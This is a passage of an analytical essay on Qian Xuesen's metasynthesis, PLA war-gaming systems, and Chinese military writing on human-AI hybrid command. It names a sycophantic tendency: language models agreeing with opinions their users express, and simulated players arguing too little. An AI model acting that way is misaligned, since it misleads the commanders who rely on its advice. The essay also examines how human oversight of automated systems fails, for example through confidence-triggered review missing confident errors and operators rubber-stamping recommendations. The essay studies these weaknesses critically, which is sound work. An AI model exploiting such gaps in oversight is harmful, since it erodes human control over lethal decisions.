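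In 1997 Hu moved from NUDT, the defence technology university in Changsha, to the National Defense University, reportedly on the orders of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. He had worked on military information systems, but senior leaders noticed him for his knowledge of systems engineering, which they believed war games needed. In 1999 the PLA brought its scattered laboratories and games into one organisation based at the National Defense University, with Hu as chief designer.

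A single organisation could stop the duplication, but it could also make errors harder to notice. When several centres write their own models, conflicting results show that at least one model is wrong. If every command trains on the same model, they all learn its mistakes, and there are no conflicting results to reveal them.

Hu's team interviewed hundreds of officers in several military regions and wrote more than ten million lines of code. The interviews resemble the first stage of metasynthesis, in which modellers collect what experts know, but any competent software team would also interview its users. The first product, the "Whetstone" series, appeared in the early 2000s and trained commanders to run a campaign over an internal network. The "Absolute Victory" series dealt with national strategy and added economic and political factors to the military ones. Hu also seems to have designed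 a networked game in which several players make strategic decisions. In 2007 he apparently began work on a system to link strategy to individual campaigns.

### Why put people inside the simulation?

Hu and his colleague Si Guangya, who wrote a 2009 textbook on war simulation with others, treat war as a complex system. Commanders learn, bluff and change their plans in response to one another, and nobody has equations for this behavior. Hu's solution was to have the computer calculate movement, supply and losses while real officers make the decisions.

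This idea starts from the same premise as Qian's 1990 article but gives people a different job. In the grain-price study, experts helped build the model and then judged its results from outside, whereas the players in a war game shape its events through their choices. The players are also trying to beat one another, while Qian's experts were trying to agree. An officer playing the enemy has a strong reason to look for flaws in a plan, which gives some protection against the deference that can spoil a seminar.

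Prussian officers adopted a war game with human players and umpires in the 1820s, long before Qian's and Hu's work. Hsieh (2023), of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, distinguishes two kinds of computer simulation with different origins. Computer-assisted war games grew out of board games and mainly train people to make decisions. Modelling and simulation grew out of operations research and uses many random runs to compare plans. Qian's combat laboratory of 1979 is a form of modelling and simulation, while Hu's training games are mostly computer-assisted war games.

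Some evidence from outside China supports including people in war games. In experiments published in 2002 and 2005, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green gave people descriptions of real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover, without saying which conflicts they were. People who used unaided judgement to predict which of several decisions the parties had made were right about three times in ten, hardly better than picking at random. Game theorists did little better. Students who acted out the parties' roles reached the actual decision about six times in ten. The gap is large, although Green tested only eight conflicts and none was a military campaign.

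### How a strategic game works

Public accounts of "Absolute Victory" describe its level and subject matter but not its rules. A hypothetical blockade shows how a strategic game of this type can work and why economic and political factors matter.

Suppose Red announces that it will stop and search ships bound for Blue. One team of officers plays Red's leadership, another plays Blue's, and a third plays Green, a neutral power that trades with both. Each turn represents a week. In the database, Blue burns 70 units of fuel a week, imports the same amount, and has 280 in storage.

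Red's team orders the searches. The computer's shipping model estimates that frightened shipowners will cut deliveries by 40 per cent, to 42 units a week. Blue now draws 28 units a week from storage and will run out in ten weeks. Red's players expect Blue to give in before then.

Blue's players ration fuel and cut its use by a fifth, to 56 units. The weekly loss falls to 14 units, so the stock will last 20 weeks. Green's players use the extra time to organise naval escorts, and Red has to decide whether to fire on them. The umpires rule on questions the models don't cover, such as whether a damaged escort brings Green into the war. At the end, the computer provides a record of each team's orders, what the team knew when it gave them, and how the fuel, ships and forces changed. The teams then discuss which decisions mattered.

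A simulation without players could have included rationing only if its builder had thought of it. Players can respond in ways the builder did not anticipate, while the computer calculates consequences the players might get wrong, such as that cutting use by one-fifth doubles the time available.

Umpires can ruin such a game. In May 1942 Japanese officers war-gamed their coming attack on Midway, and an umpire ruled that American bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Ugaki Matome, the fleet's chief of staff, who was directing the game, reduced this to three hits and one carrier sunk, and that carrier reappeared in the next stage. Ugaki had some reason to doubt the ruling, because high-level bombers seldom hit moving ships. But his change also removed a warning that the carriers were vulnerable, and the Americans sank four of them the following month.

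The PLA had a similar problem with its war games. Chinese writers cited by War on the Rocks complained that older games followed a script or depended on subjective assessments. They argued that computers allowed freer play and more objective results. In one game that produced heavy casualty figures, the players could see the algorithm used to calculate them.

Showing the algorithm is an improvement, since an officer who knows that the model gives each missile a 60 per cent chance of hitting can ask where that figure came from. But the computer moves much of the subjective judgement from the umpire, who makes it in front of the players, to the modeller, who made it years earlier. Few players could check the rest of the system themselves, since reading ten million lines of code at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take almost a year.

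### Training and testing plans

PLA writers wanted the games to get commanders used to incomplete information and to deciding faster as conditions changed. Metasynthesis, with its repeated rounds, is much slower. The two are compatible in the games because experts can argue over the models for months before an exercise, and commanders then make quick decisions during it.

The Chinese evidence that this training worked is thin. War on the Rocks cites a press report in which the chief of staff of a group army, a corps-sized formation, credited simulated uncertainty with thoroughly changing how commanders and their staffs think, but an officer is unlikely to tell the Chinese press that a favoured programme failed. Hu also won national and military science awards, which show that the authorities valued his work. No published trial seems to have compared officers who trained on "Whetstone" with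 officers trained another way.

Games with human players are also poor at estimating how likely a plan is to succeed. A plan with only an even chance of success would win at least three games out of four 31 per cent of the time, so three Red wins in four plays of the blockade game would be weak evidence that its plan is good. Playing 100 games would give a better estimate, but each might occupy dozens of senior officers for several days. The players would also learn from each game, so by the hundredth they would no longer play as they did in the first. A fully automatic simulation can run 100 times overnight, but its builder has to decide in advance how everyone will behave.

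### Military seminar halls on paper

The clearest direct use of Qian's method in Hu's work is a proposed seminar hall. *Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering* (Wang, Zheng and Liu, 2021) credits Hu's group with using metasynthesis to design an environment for discussing military strategic decisions, called XOD. The paper's description supports calling XOD a proposal, but does not show that generals used it to choose a strategy.

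The Academy of Military Sciences has also published on the hall. In *Research Status of Hall for Workshop of Metasynthetic Engineering and Development Opportunities*, Xie, Feng and Geng (2020) acknowledge that research interest had cooled in recent years and that people were asking whether the idea was out of date. They make the case for a hall for strategic assessment and explore how AI could support it. They don't mention a successful hall of this kind at the academy, which suggests it didn't have one, although secrecy might explain the omission.

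The aerospace institutes, where Qian's methods began, seem to have published more about civilian uses than about war. Yu Jingyuan's institute studied prices and wages, and Wang and colleagues describe an aerospace systems institute that based a water-management platform on the hall. In 2017 the Second Academy, an aerospace institute that develops missiles, published *基于综合集成研讨厅的群体智能设计研究* (roughly, "Swarm-intelligence design based on the seminar hall"), which concerns design rather than war gaming. Hu is NUDT's best-documented contribution to this work.

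Wang and colleagues blame the hall's limited use on poor understanding of it and on the technology of the time. They work at the institute where Dai Ruwei led the macroeconomic project, and Wang wrote papers on the hall with him, so they may be inclined to excuse the method. Technology can't be the whole explanation, because the same computers and networks were good enough for Hu's war games. The PLA also had an obvious need for war games, because it had to train officers every year and had little recent combat experience to draw on. A strategic seminar hall, by contrast, needed leaders willing to bring their real choices to a panel for questioning.

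### Modelling the players

By 2021 Hu wanted the games themselves to model cognition. Hu and Qi (2021), in *Intelligent Wargaming System*, call this the most important feature of the next generation of war games. In the blockade game, the computer has to track how much fuel Blue has. To play Blue, it would also need to represent how much fuel Blue's leaders think they have, how long they expect the shortage to last and what they believe Red will do next. Earlier games could leave these judgements to the people playing Blue.

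Hu and his colleagues also wrote that a war-game system should be treated as a "living organism", Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. They meant that it should keep evolving with the outside world and take in new factors such as drones and social media. This goes further than the 1990 procedure, which stopped once the experts found the results credible. Constant revision suits a changing subject, but it makes the system harder to test. If a plan fails in this year's game after succeeding in last year's, analysts have to find out whether the fault lies in the plan or the model.

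A program that learns to play also needs examples, and strategic decisions provide very few. For the next generation of strategic games, Xi and Meng suggest producing artificial examples with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network generates examples, another is trained to tell them from real ones, and both improve through the competition. The generated decisions may be varied and plausible, but they can't supply facts about real leaders that are missing from the original examples. Xi and Meng also propose keeping people involved while the program learns its strategies. Si and Wang (2021), in *Challenges and Reflection on Next-generation Large-scale Computer Wargame System*, also include human-computer interaction among the key technologies. These are plans for future systems, and they lead into the PLA's current discussion of people and AI making decisions together.

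### Sorting the cases by use

A proposal describes something to build, a prototype shows that it can run, and a training tool has users who practise on it. A game or hall counts as a planning system only if a document connects it to a real decision. In an ancient story, the philosopher Mozi prevented the state of Chu from attacking Song by playing out the siege and showing that the defenders had an answer to every assault. His game would meet this standard if the story were reliable history.

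| Case | Best-supported label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Whetstone" | Training tool | War on the Rocks describes its use for command training |
| "Absolute Victory" | Strategic game, probably for training | War on the Rocks describes its level and contents |
| Networked strategic decision game | Prototype or training tool | War on the Rocks attributes the design to Hu, with some uncertainty |
| XOD seminar environment | Proposal | Wang and colleagues list it as a proposal by Hu's group |
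| AI-supported hall for strategic assessment | Proposal | Xie and colleagues discuss its prospects |
| "Intelligent" war-game system | Proposal | Hu and Qi set out a framework for it |

There is no public evidence of use in real planning in any of these cases. Cociani (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, found that the PLA used war games to educate officers, try out AI and new concepts, and recruit graduates. Hsieh describes American computer war games as important for drafting and checking operational plans as well as for training, so the PLA could have used its own games for planning too. It would have good reason to keep such use secret, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that none exists.

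## What do Chinese military writers now mean by hybrid decision-making?

Hybrid decision-making (人机混合决策) means that a person and an AI system both contribute to one command decision. In the usual Chinese account, the machine gathers information, drafts plans and estimates their results, and the commander chooses. The term does not specify how much each contributes, and it does not seem to have a fixed official definition. Chinese military writers often describe the same arrangement by other names.

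Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu (2026) of the PLA National Defense University come close to defining hybrid decision-making in an article in *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper. The article, *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (roughly, "AI is reshaping command support in modern war"), describes a "hybrid command architecture" (混合指挥架构) in which AI helps to play out the options and people make the final choice.

Li and Ji, however, describe foreign armies. One of their examples is Marichka, a system Ukraine introduced in 2026. It compares the two sides' forces, marks likely losses and draws several possible plans on a map, while the commander still chooses the targets, the timing and the forces. The article is therefore better evidence of how PLA teachers understand the idea than of what the PLA has built.

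### Fusion, collaboration and the loop

Human-machine fusion (人机融合) is the broadest of the related terms. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (Li Zhe, Wang Ke and colleagues, 2025), a review covering military, medical and driving applications, presents fusion as a stage between today's limited AI and future general AI. It sorts fusion decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative ones, so a decision can count as fusion even if the machine leads.

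Human-machine collaboration (人机协同) means that people and machines work on a task together. Li Zhe and colleagues treat it as one type of fusion. Military writers also use the term for work that involves no joint command decision, such as a pilot flying alongside drones.

"Human in the loop" (人在回路) is about where human approval comes in the process. In *把握作战体系智能化演进特征* (roughly, "Understanding how combat systems become intelligent"), Sheng, Liang and Song (2026) distinguish three positions. A person in the loop approves each step, a person on the loop supervises and can intervene, and with people out of the loop, the system adapts by itself. They expect armies to move through these positions in order, though they say only that the last may come eventually.

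Suppose a program detects that shelling has closed a road and proposes a new route for an ammunition convoy. If the convoy waits for an officer's approval, the officer is in the loop and the decision is clearly hybrid. If the convoy takes the new route after 60 seconds unless the officer objects, the officer is on the loop, and the decision is hybrid only if 60 seconds is long enough to check the route on the map. If the convoy takes the new route and the officer reads about it afterwards, people contributed only the rules that the program followed.

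### Six recent texts

Three more texts show how widely the accounts vary. Chen Xichun and Zhu Huifang (2026), in *从"工作流"看作战指挥* (roughly, "Command seen as a workflow"), borrow the idea of a workflow from office automation. They want the army to put battlefield information into standard codes and break each decision into tasks done in a fixed order, while giving lower levels some authority to adapt.

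The second, *PLA Daily*'s *作战指挥素养何以应对算法挑战* (roughly, "How command skills can meet the challenge of algorithms"), appeared on 3 December 2026 and defends the human part of the work. The third, *Review of intelligent recommendation methods for operational scheme* (Jiao, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is a technical review that compares ways for a computer to recommend a plan.

| Text | What the machine does | What the commander does | Who decides | Qian or metasynthesis cited? |
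|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng, Liang and Song, November 2026 | Tracks the situation, processes data, does dangerous work, acts on preset rules | Judges strategy, risk and ethics; designs the rules | The machine within the rules; people as final arbiters | No |
| Li and Ji, October 2026 | Combines intelligence, drafts plans, assesses damage | Makes strategic judgements and key decisions | The commander | No |
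| Chen and Zhu, June 2026 | Routes information, tracks tasks and shortages | Makes the main decision and delegates parts of its execution | The commander, with some authority lower down | No |
| *PLA Daily*, 3 December 2026 | Calculates quickly, recognises patterns, handles large amounts of information | Reads the situation, judges values, bears final responsibility | The commander | Not in its summary |
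| Li Zhe and colleagues, 2025 | Depends on the type of decision | Depends on the type of decision | A person, the machine or both | Not in the abstract |
| Jiao and colleagues, 2026 | Recommends plans by search, reasoning or learning from data | Receives the recommendation | The commander, by implication | Not in the abstract |

The *PLA Daily* essay of 3 December is closest to Qian's division between calculation and judgement. The newspaper articles don't name him, but such articles carry no reference lists, so this is weak evidence about what their writers have read. Xie, Feng and Geng naturally cite him in their Academy of Military Sciences paper on the seminar hall.

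The largest disagreement in the table is about when people decide. In Li and Ji's account, the commander chooses between plans for the battle at hand. Sheng, Liang and Song would have people make much of that choice earlier, by writing rules of engagement and setting limits on authority. Many "micro-decision centres" would then sense, judge and act within those rules.

Suppose a commander signs a rule that an air-defence battery may fire at any aircraft that fails to identify itself within 20 seconds. The commander has decided about a class of aircraft without seeing any of them. If the battery fires while the commander is asleep, "final arbiter" can only mean someone who reviews the result and changes the rule. Sheng, Liang and Song partly recognise this problem, since they argue that more autonomous systems need more human rules and supervision.

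Other PLA writers look for a compromise. *善于向"柔性指挥"要战斗力* (roughly, "Getting combat power from flexible command"), published in *PLA Daily* in October 2026, recommends delegating authority dynamically while keeping command centralised and unified. Someone still has to specify which decisions a brigade may make when it loses contact with headquarters.

### How this differs from the seminar hall

People in a hybrid command post have far less time than those in Qian's seminar hall, where a panel could spend months on one problem. *PLA Daily* (2021) argued that war no longer allows such delays. It said that a combat cycle, from observing to acting, took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 10 minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were striking targets almost as soon as they found them.

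Going from three days to ten minutes is a 432-fold reduction, but the figures fit finding and hitting a target much better than planning a campaign. American planning for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took more than a year, even if aircraft could strike a new target within minutes. The figures don't show that the seminar hall is too slow for every command decision, because some leave hours or weeks for discussion.

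Qian's hall and the hybrid decision-making in PLA texts also differ in who takes part. Supporters of the hall expect its mix of experts to produce something that no member had at the start. Dai Ruwei (2011), in *社会智能科学的形成和发展* (roughly, "The formation and development of social intelligence science"), describes the hall as an application of this "social intelligence". The PLA texts mostly discuss one commander, a staff and a machine. The staff also includes specialists, but they work for the commander whose plan they may need to criticise.

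Many current writers would rather have the machine learn from data than have experts help write the model's equations, as they do in Qian's procedure. Zhou, Liu and Zhang, in *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入* (roughly, "On bringing AI into military command decisions"), expect decisions based on complete data to replace those based on intuition and experience. They call AI the battlefield's "all-source analyst". They also want commanders to test plans in simulation before acting, an idea very close to Qian's combat laboratory of 1979.

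It is strange to expect "complete data" about war. Sheng, Liang and Song list the sources as combat, training, exercises and tests, but the PLA has had little recent combat, so most of the data would have to come from the other three. The people who design the exercises and tests still shape a model built from such data, but their influence is harder to see than it would be in an equation.

Jiao and colleagues describe the technical side of this trade-off. Traditional methods of comparing plans are easy to understand, and a user can follow each step. But they rely heavily on assumptions and expert judgement, and people have to write the formulas by hand, which may be impossible when the parts of a plan affect one another in complicated ways. These methods suit fixed options in a situation that isn't changing. Learning from data may work better in a complicated battle, but the staff can't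 check the result line by line.

The most important difference between the two approaches is how they treat disagreement. Qian's group revises the model until its experts find the result credible. Sheng, Liang and Song propose human review points in the chain of decisions, and an automatic switch to human judgement when the system's confidence is low. An officer's objection doesn't trigger this switch.

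This safeguard misses errors that the system makes with high confidence. Suppose a system makes 1,000 judgements, 900 with high confidence and 100 with low confidence. If 3 per cent of the high-confidence judgements are wrong, that is 27 errors. If 30 of the low-confidence judgements are also wrong, reviewers who see only those 100 cases can catch at most 30 of the 57 errors. An enemy will also try to cause more high-confidence errors, for example by using decoys that the system identifies with high confidence as real launchers.

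### A disputed river crossing

Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river at 04:00. By 22:00 the night before, heavy rain has fallen upstream. The staff want to wait, but the model recommends crossing on time. It estimates a 76 per cent chance of success for crossing on time and only 60 per cent after a one-day delay, because enemy reserves are approaching.

The model's 76 per cent is the product of a 95 per cent chance that the floating bridge survives the current and an 80 per cent chance that the brigade succeeds if the bridge holds. The chief engineer accepts the second figure but thinks the bridge has only a 60 per cent chance of surviving. If the engineer is right, crossing now has a 48 per cent chance of success, and waiting is better.

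In a seminar hall, the chair would collect estimates and ask for reasons. The engineer would mention the bridge, and the modellers would check the source of their figure and might find that it came from summer exercises on a calmer river. They would then run the model again with other values. Crossing beats waiting only if the bridge's chance of surviving is above 75 per cent, since 0.75 × 0.80 is 0.60. The group could then send a patrol to measure the current. After the patrol reported, the group would continue until everyone found the result credible, and the commander would decide.

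The experts have only six hours. If they are still arguing at 04:00, the brigade does not cross, and those who wanted to wait get their way without persuading anyone. Qian's stopping rule therefore favours one side whenever doing nothing is an option. A hall that worked to a deadline would need a different rule, such as reporting both opinions to the commander at 03:00.

In the hybrid procedure, the system shows the commander two plans, marked 76 and 60 per cent. It has plenty of data from the summer exercises, so it reports high confidence and does not flag the decision for human review. The chief of staff objects. The commander can settle the matter in ten minutes, but the PLA writers who call for human judgement give little guidance on how to weigh the objection.

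Suppose the commander thinks the model and the engineer are equally likely to be right about the bridge. Crossing then has a 62 per cent chance of success, the average of 76 and 48, which is barely better than the 60 per cent chance from waiting. If a patrol can find out who is right before 04:00 without alerting the enemy, the brigade can cross in the good case and wait in the bad one. Its chance of success then rises to 68 per cent, the average of 76 and 60.

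So the patrol adds six percentage points, while choosing the better plan without it adds two. But the commander will think of the patrol only after learning that the whole dispute is about the bridge. The hall's members are more likely to reveal this because they have to give reasons. A hybrid system could reveal it in seconds if its designers made it list the assumptions that would reverse its recommendation.

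Under the rule-based approach of Sheng, Liang and Song, engineers and commanders might have agreed months earlier that a brigade should not cross if the current is faster than two metres a second. The bridging unit would measure the current and act on the result. This gives experts time to argue about the limit, and a seminar would suit that well. The rule fails when there is a danger they did not consider, such as the flood carrying tree trunks into the bridge.

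### Language models in the discussion

A language model could join such an argument as another participant, but Chinese military publications offer little evidence that anyone has tried this with real staffs. In *Design of large language model application of data middle platform*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a model for command and control that draws on a shared store of data. In one sample exchange, a user asks what steps a commander normally takes to reach a decision, and the model's answer begins with studying the enemy, judging the situation and drafting plans. This textbook answer would help a junior officer more than a brigade commander who needs an opinion about a crossing planned for that night.

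Li and Ji's closest military example comes from Japan. In March 2026, the country's defence procurement agency hired Fujitsu to develop a system in which several AI agents work together on a conclusion to help a commander decide. The budget is about 100 million yen, well under a million US dollars, and the agency wants the system finished by 2028. Li and Ji call this "AI staff" a reason for vigilance, although they speak well of human-machine command in general.

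Wu and Or's 2025 proposal to add AI agents to metasynthesis is more direct, but it is not specifically military. A hall with such agents could work much faster than Qian's, because the agents can search the river records, rewrite the model and run it again within minutes.

Adding agents improves an estimate less when their errors are correlated. If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, averaging them reduces error as much as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. Five agents built on the same language model might have errors with a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their estimates would then reduce error only as much as averaging about 1.2 independent ones, and using fifty such agents would barely improve on that. An agent that works from different data, such as the patrol's measurements, would add much more.

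Simulated discussions can also be too agreeable. In 2024 Max Lamparth and colleagues compared American national-security experts with language models in a war game about a US-China crisis. The models' choices were often similar to the experts', but the players the models simulated argued with one another much less than the experts did. Those models are now very old, but the result is still a good reason to check whether newer agents really disagree with one another before a commander treats their agreement as evidence.

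Agents have one advantage over a junior officer because they have no career to protect. But language models tend to agree with opinions their users express. A staff could reduce this problem by getting the agents' answers before telling them what the commander prefers. It could also ask one agent to argue for the engineer and another to plan the enemy's response.

### Who leads when the machine drafts the options?

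A commander who chooses among a machine's plans has the final say, but may have little influence on the result. Suppose a brigade could carry out 40 different plans and the system shows the commander three. The system has rejected 37 plans before the commander rejects two, and if the best plan was among the 37, the commander cannot choose it.

This is an old problem, because human staffs also reduce many possibilities to a few. But a commander can ask a staff officer why a plan was left out, and can learn over time which officers are too cautious. The commander can get a similar explanation from a machine only if its designers made its reasoning traceable.

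Speed can weaken human control even more. An officer who needs three minutes to check a recommendation can check 20 in an hour. If the system makes 40, half go through without a proper check, whatever the regulations require. Two cases from recent wars show how this can happen.

Li and Ji mention Lavender, an Israeli system that uses communications, social connections and movements to identify suspected fighters in Gaza, and note the fierce dispute over its risk to civilians. In 2024 the magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that people often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers were right, a person was formally in the loop but had almost no chance to find a mistake.

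In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators were "on the loop", meaning that they could intervene, but their training gave them little reason to.

People can still lead in practice if they have enough time, can see the reasons for a recommendation and can add a plan of their own. An army could test whether commanders are leading by secretly including some bad recommendations in exercises and counting how many they reject. Counting rejections in normal use would not be enough, since a commander might accept 98 per cent of a system's plans either because the plans are excellent or because the commander has stopped reading them.

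### What Chinese authors doubt

Chinese writers recognise several of these problems. Sheng, Liang and Song warn that even a system's developers may not fully understand how it reaches a decision. Staff might then be unable to spot a misjudgement, find its cause or establish who was responsible. The three authors want testing throughout a system's life, a record of how it produced each plan, and stability tests that it must pass before use.

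They also worry about the connections between systems. An enemy can corrupt training data, attack communications or fool sensors, and automatic decisions can then spread one failure through the whole force. They recommend distributing functions across a network so that the loss of one part does not stop the rest. Distributing functions protects better against the loss of a headquarters than against a false report, because a well-connected network will send the false report to everyone.

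A different worry is that AI makes war look more certain than it is. According to *PLA Daily*'s *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (roughly, "Uncertainty in intelligent command"), from November 2026, AI leaves uncertainty in every link of the chain of command and makes that uncertainty harder to see. If a recommendation depends on five independent steps, each 95 per cent reliable, all five will be right only about 77 per cent of the time. An officer who sees a clear map and a single recommended plan may not realise this.

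*辩证看待精确指挥* (roughly, "A balanced view of precise command"), published in *PLA Daily* in June 2026, similarly warns against pursuing precision in a mechanical or absolute way. In the river example, the weakest part of the seemingly exact 76 per cent figure was an estimate from the wrong season.

Some published doubts about AI are partly diplomatic. Xie Siqiang (2026), in *推动智能向善，共筑安全屏障* (roughly, "Steering AI towards good and building security together"), warns that biased data may magnify strategic misjudgements and that autonomous systems could escalate a conflict if people lose control of them. Xie works at the Academy of Military Sciences, but wrote the article for an international security forum in Beijing and used it to praise China's proposals for AI governance. The article also repeats the official position that people must control AI, which Xi Jinping stated in July (Xinhua 2026,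 *强化风险意识 确保安全可控*). The technical warnings of Sheng, Liang and Song are better evidence of what military specialists worry about, because they describe particular failures and remedies.

The hardest problem for these writers is that they want AI to save time, but their remedies take time. Li and Ji warn that an algorithm's speed also magnifies the harm from its mistakes, so they want human review and a clear chain of responsibility. If every recommendation needs careful review, the command post loses much of its speed. If only a few need it, someone has to choose which ones, and the machine's confidence is an unreliable guide.

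Human reviewers also need practice. Sheng, Liang and Song expect that as systems become more intelligent, people will need better understanding, stronger ethics and more ability to handle emergencies. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation tends to leave people with the hardest tasks while taking away the routine work that kept them skilled. An officer who has spent ten years approving a machine's crossing plans may struggle to write one if the system fails.

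## Did Qian's tradition shape Chinese military views of command, or do other causes explain them?

Qian clearly influenced the institutions that model war for the PLA. His influence on what Chinese officers now write about AI in command is much harder to show, because they had at least four other reasons to write much the same things. Mao taught that people matter more than weapons, the Party insists on controlling the army, the Pentagon was promoting human-machine teams, and AI systems still make mistakes.

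### The case for influence

Qian lectured to the PLA's senior staff as early as 1979, and the department he encouraged in Changsha trained Hu Xiaofeng, who later designed the war games. According to Palladium's *The Genealogy of Chinese Cybernetics* (2022), only a handful of computers in China could run large models in the late 1970s, and the missile ministry had both computers and specialists in control theory. Officers who wanted to simulate a battle therefore had few options outside Qian's circle. The defence budget was also shrinking, so the missile scientists needed new uses for their skills.

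Wang Feiyue, a control engineer, is a later, direct link between Qian's tradition and military command. He moved from the University of Arizona to the Institute of Automation, where Dai Ruwei worked, and later also headed a research centre at NUDT. Wang proposed running a copy of an organisation on a computer alongside the real one. Staff try out decisions on the copy, and the results from each help to correct the other. He applied this method to military command and drew on Qian's work on complex systems.

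Links like these show that Qian's ideas could have reached the PLA's specialists, but not that the ideas changed what the specialists did. Qian helped found so much of Chinese systems engineering that almost anyone in the field, including people who ignore metasynthesis, is a student of one of his students.

Qian's followers also disagreed about how much to leave to people. Palladium describes a price model by Song Jian's team with 114 equations and 142 structural parameters, covering more than 200 goods. In 1984 Song proposed in *People's Daily* that systems engineering should take over government decision-making, under a central authority staffed by trained technicians. Qian's metasynthesis gave far more weight to experts' judgement. If both approaches count as "Qian's tradition", a PLA article could favour commanders or computers and still seem to confirm his influence. A fair test of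 that influence therefore requires evidence of metasynthesis in particular.

### What each rival explanation predicts

Mao made his argument about people and weapons in lectures in May and June 1938, against Chinese who thought Japan's stronger industry would decide the war. In *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he reasons that people have to wield military and economic power, and that Japan's rulers were a small minority relying on coercion. A weaker country with popular support could therefore overtake a stronger one in a long war.

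The "people" in this argument are mainly whole populations, so an officer could accept the argument and still let a computer plan a campaign. Later in the lectures, Mao comes closer to the subject of command when he says that only human beings have a "conscious dynamic role", in which they draw plans from the facts and act on them.

Mao also used calculation. He estimated that Japan would need at least fifty divisions, or about one and a half million men, and up to two years to take Canton, Wuhan and Lanzhou and link them up. Japan took Canton and Wuhan that October and never took Lanzhou. A PLA officer could have learned from these lectures, without Qian, to combine rough numbers with a judgement of morale. If Mao is the main source of current views, we would expect PLA writers to locate the human advantage in courage and political conviction, and to treat too much faith in algorithms as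 a form of the old error that weapons decide wars.

Party control is another possible explanation. Mao wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun, and the principle goes back to a Red Army meeting at Gutian in 1929. The Party's leader normally chairs the Central Military Commission, and units have political officers and Party committees. The Party controls officers through promotion, discipline and punishment, none of which works on an algorithm, so it needs a person to answer for each important decision. If this explanation is right, we would expect PLA writers to reserve final decisions for senior commanders, ask for records of who decided what, and worry about delegation.

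But Party control could also be a reason to prefer machines to officers. Since about 2015 the PLA's own press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. Leaders who doubt their officers may prefer a program that applies headquarters' rules the same way every time. If Party control is the explanation, we should therefore expect control from above, which may leave very little to the officer nearest the fighting.

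The American explanation starts in the late 2000s with Deep Green, a Pentagon research programme for software that would suggest options to a commander and simulate how each might turn out. In 2014 the Pentagon began the "Third Offset", a wider effort to keep its lead over China and Russia through new technology. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, particularly promoted "human-machine collaboration", in which a computer helps a person decide, and "combat teaming", in which people fight alongside unmanned systems. If PLA writers borrowed from these programmes, the same terms should appear in Chinese soon afterwards, with American examples.

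The simplest explanation is that people keep the jobs that machines do badly, in China as anywhere else. If so, the human share of the work should shrink as machines improve, whatever Mao or Qian taught.

| Explanation | What it predicts in PLA writing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Qian's metasynthesis | Experts from several fields challenge the model and make its builders revise it; people lead permanently | No such procedure, or a human role that ends when machines improve |
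| Mao on people and weapons | Morale and political conviction are the main human advantages | Writers value people mainly for analysis and judgement |
| Party control | Senior commanders keep final authority and answer for the result | Wide freedom for machines or junior officers without rules from above |
| American borrowing | American terms and examples follow American programmes | The same ideas appear in China first |
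| Limits of the technology | People do what machines can't yet do | People keep authority even where machines do better |

Several of these causes can operate at once, so evidence for one does not necessarily count against the others. Assessing Qian's influence means asking what would be missing from PLA thinking if he had never proposed metasynthesis.

### Timing and distinctive features

The timing favours the American and technological explanations for hybrid decision-making. Qian's principle of human-machine combination dates from the early 1990s, but the current discussion grew rapidly only about 25 years later. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In July 2017 China's cabinet published a national AI plan that called for research on hybrid human-machine intelligence and for AI support to command decisions and war games. If hybrid decision-making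 had grown out of metasynthesis, interest in the seminar hall should have risen with it, but it had declined by 2020.

The dates support Qian's influence on combat simulation. He recommended a "combat laboratory" in 1979, and the US Army did not set up its battle laboratories until 1992. The PLA can't have taken the idea from them, although their example may have encouraged it to build more. Hu's team also put officers inside computer simulations well before the Third Offset, but Prussian war games were a much older model for that.

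The content of the recent articles is a stronger test of Qian's influence than their dates. Many of them leave calculation to the machine and judgement to the commander. This division resembles Qian's, but a Chinese officer could also have found it in a textbook on human factors. In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the American psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each do better, and Licklider proposed a similar partnership in 1960.

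Qian's procedure is more distinctive because the modellers go back and change the model when an expert objects. Sheng, Liang and Song do not recommend this in their November 2026 article on intelligent combat systems. They give people the final decision, as one would expect under Party control. They distinguish people in, on and out of the loop, which are American terms. They also want the system to hand a decision to a person when its confidence is low, which is a sensible response to unreliable technology.

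Their forecast that armies will gradually move people out of the loop is even harder to reconcile with Qian, who wanted human leadership to be permanent. The technological explanation predicts a shrinking human role, though the Party could also accept one if its leaders wrote the rules.

Mao's argument does little better on this test. Recent PLA writers value the commander for reading the situation, weighing risks and values, and taking responsibility. Morale and popular support, which were central to Mao's argument in 1938, are not their main reasons for keeping people in command. Mao may still have made it easier to publish a defence of human judgement, since editors at *PLA Daily* are unlikely to object to the claim that people are decisive.

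### When does a citation show influence?

Qian is a national hero, and a Chinese author risks nothing by citing him. A reader can test whether a citation matters by deleting it and checking what else in the argument has to change.

A citation of Qian can be ceremonial or can give a reason the article needs, as two hypothetical articles about planning a river crossing illustrate. The first opens with his slogan about people in the lead, then describes a neural network that ranks three plans for the commander. This citation is ceremonial because the system would work the same way without the slogan. The second article cites the 1990 paper to explain why engineers, weather officers and intelligence staff must question the model, and why its builders must run it again after each objection. Without Qian's argument, the author would need another reason for this slow and expensive procedure.

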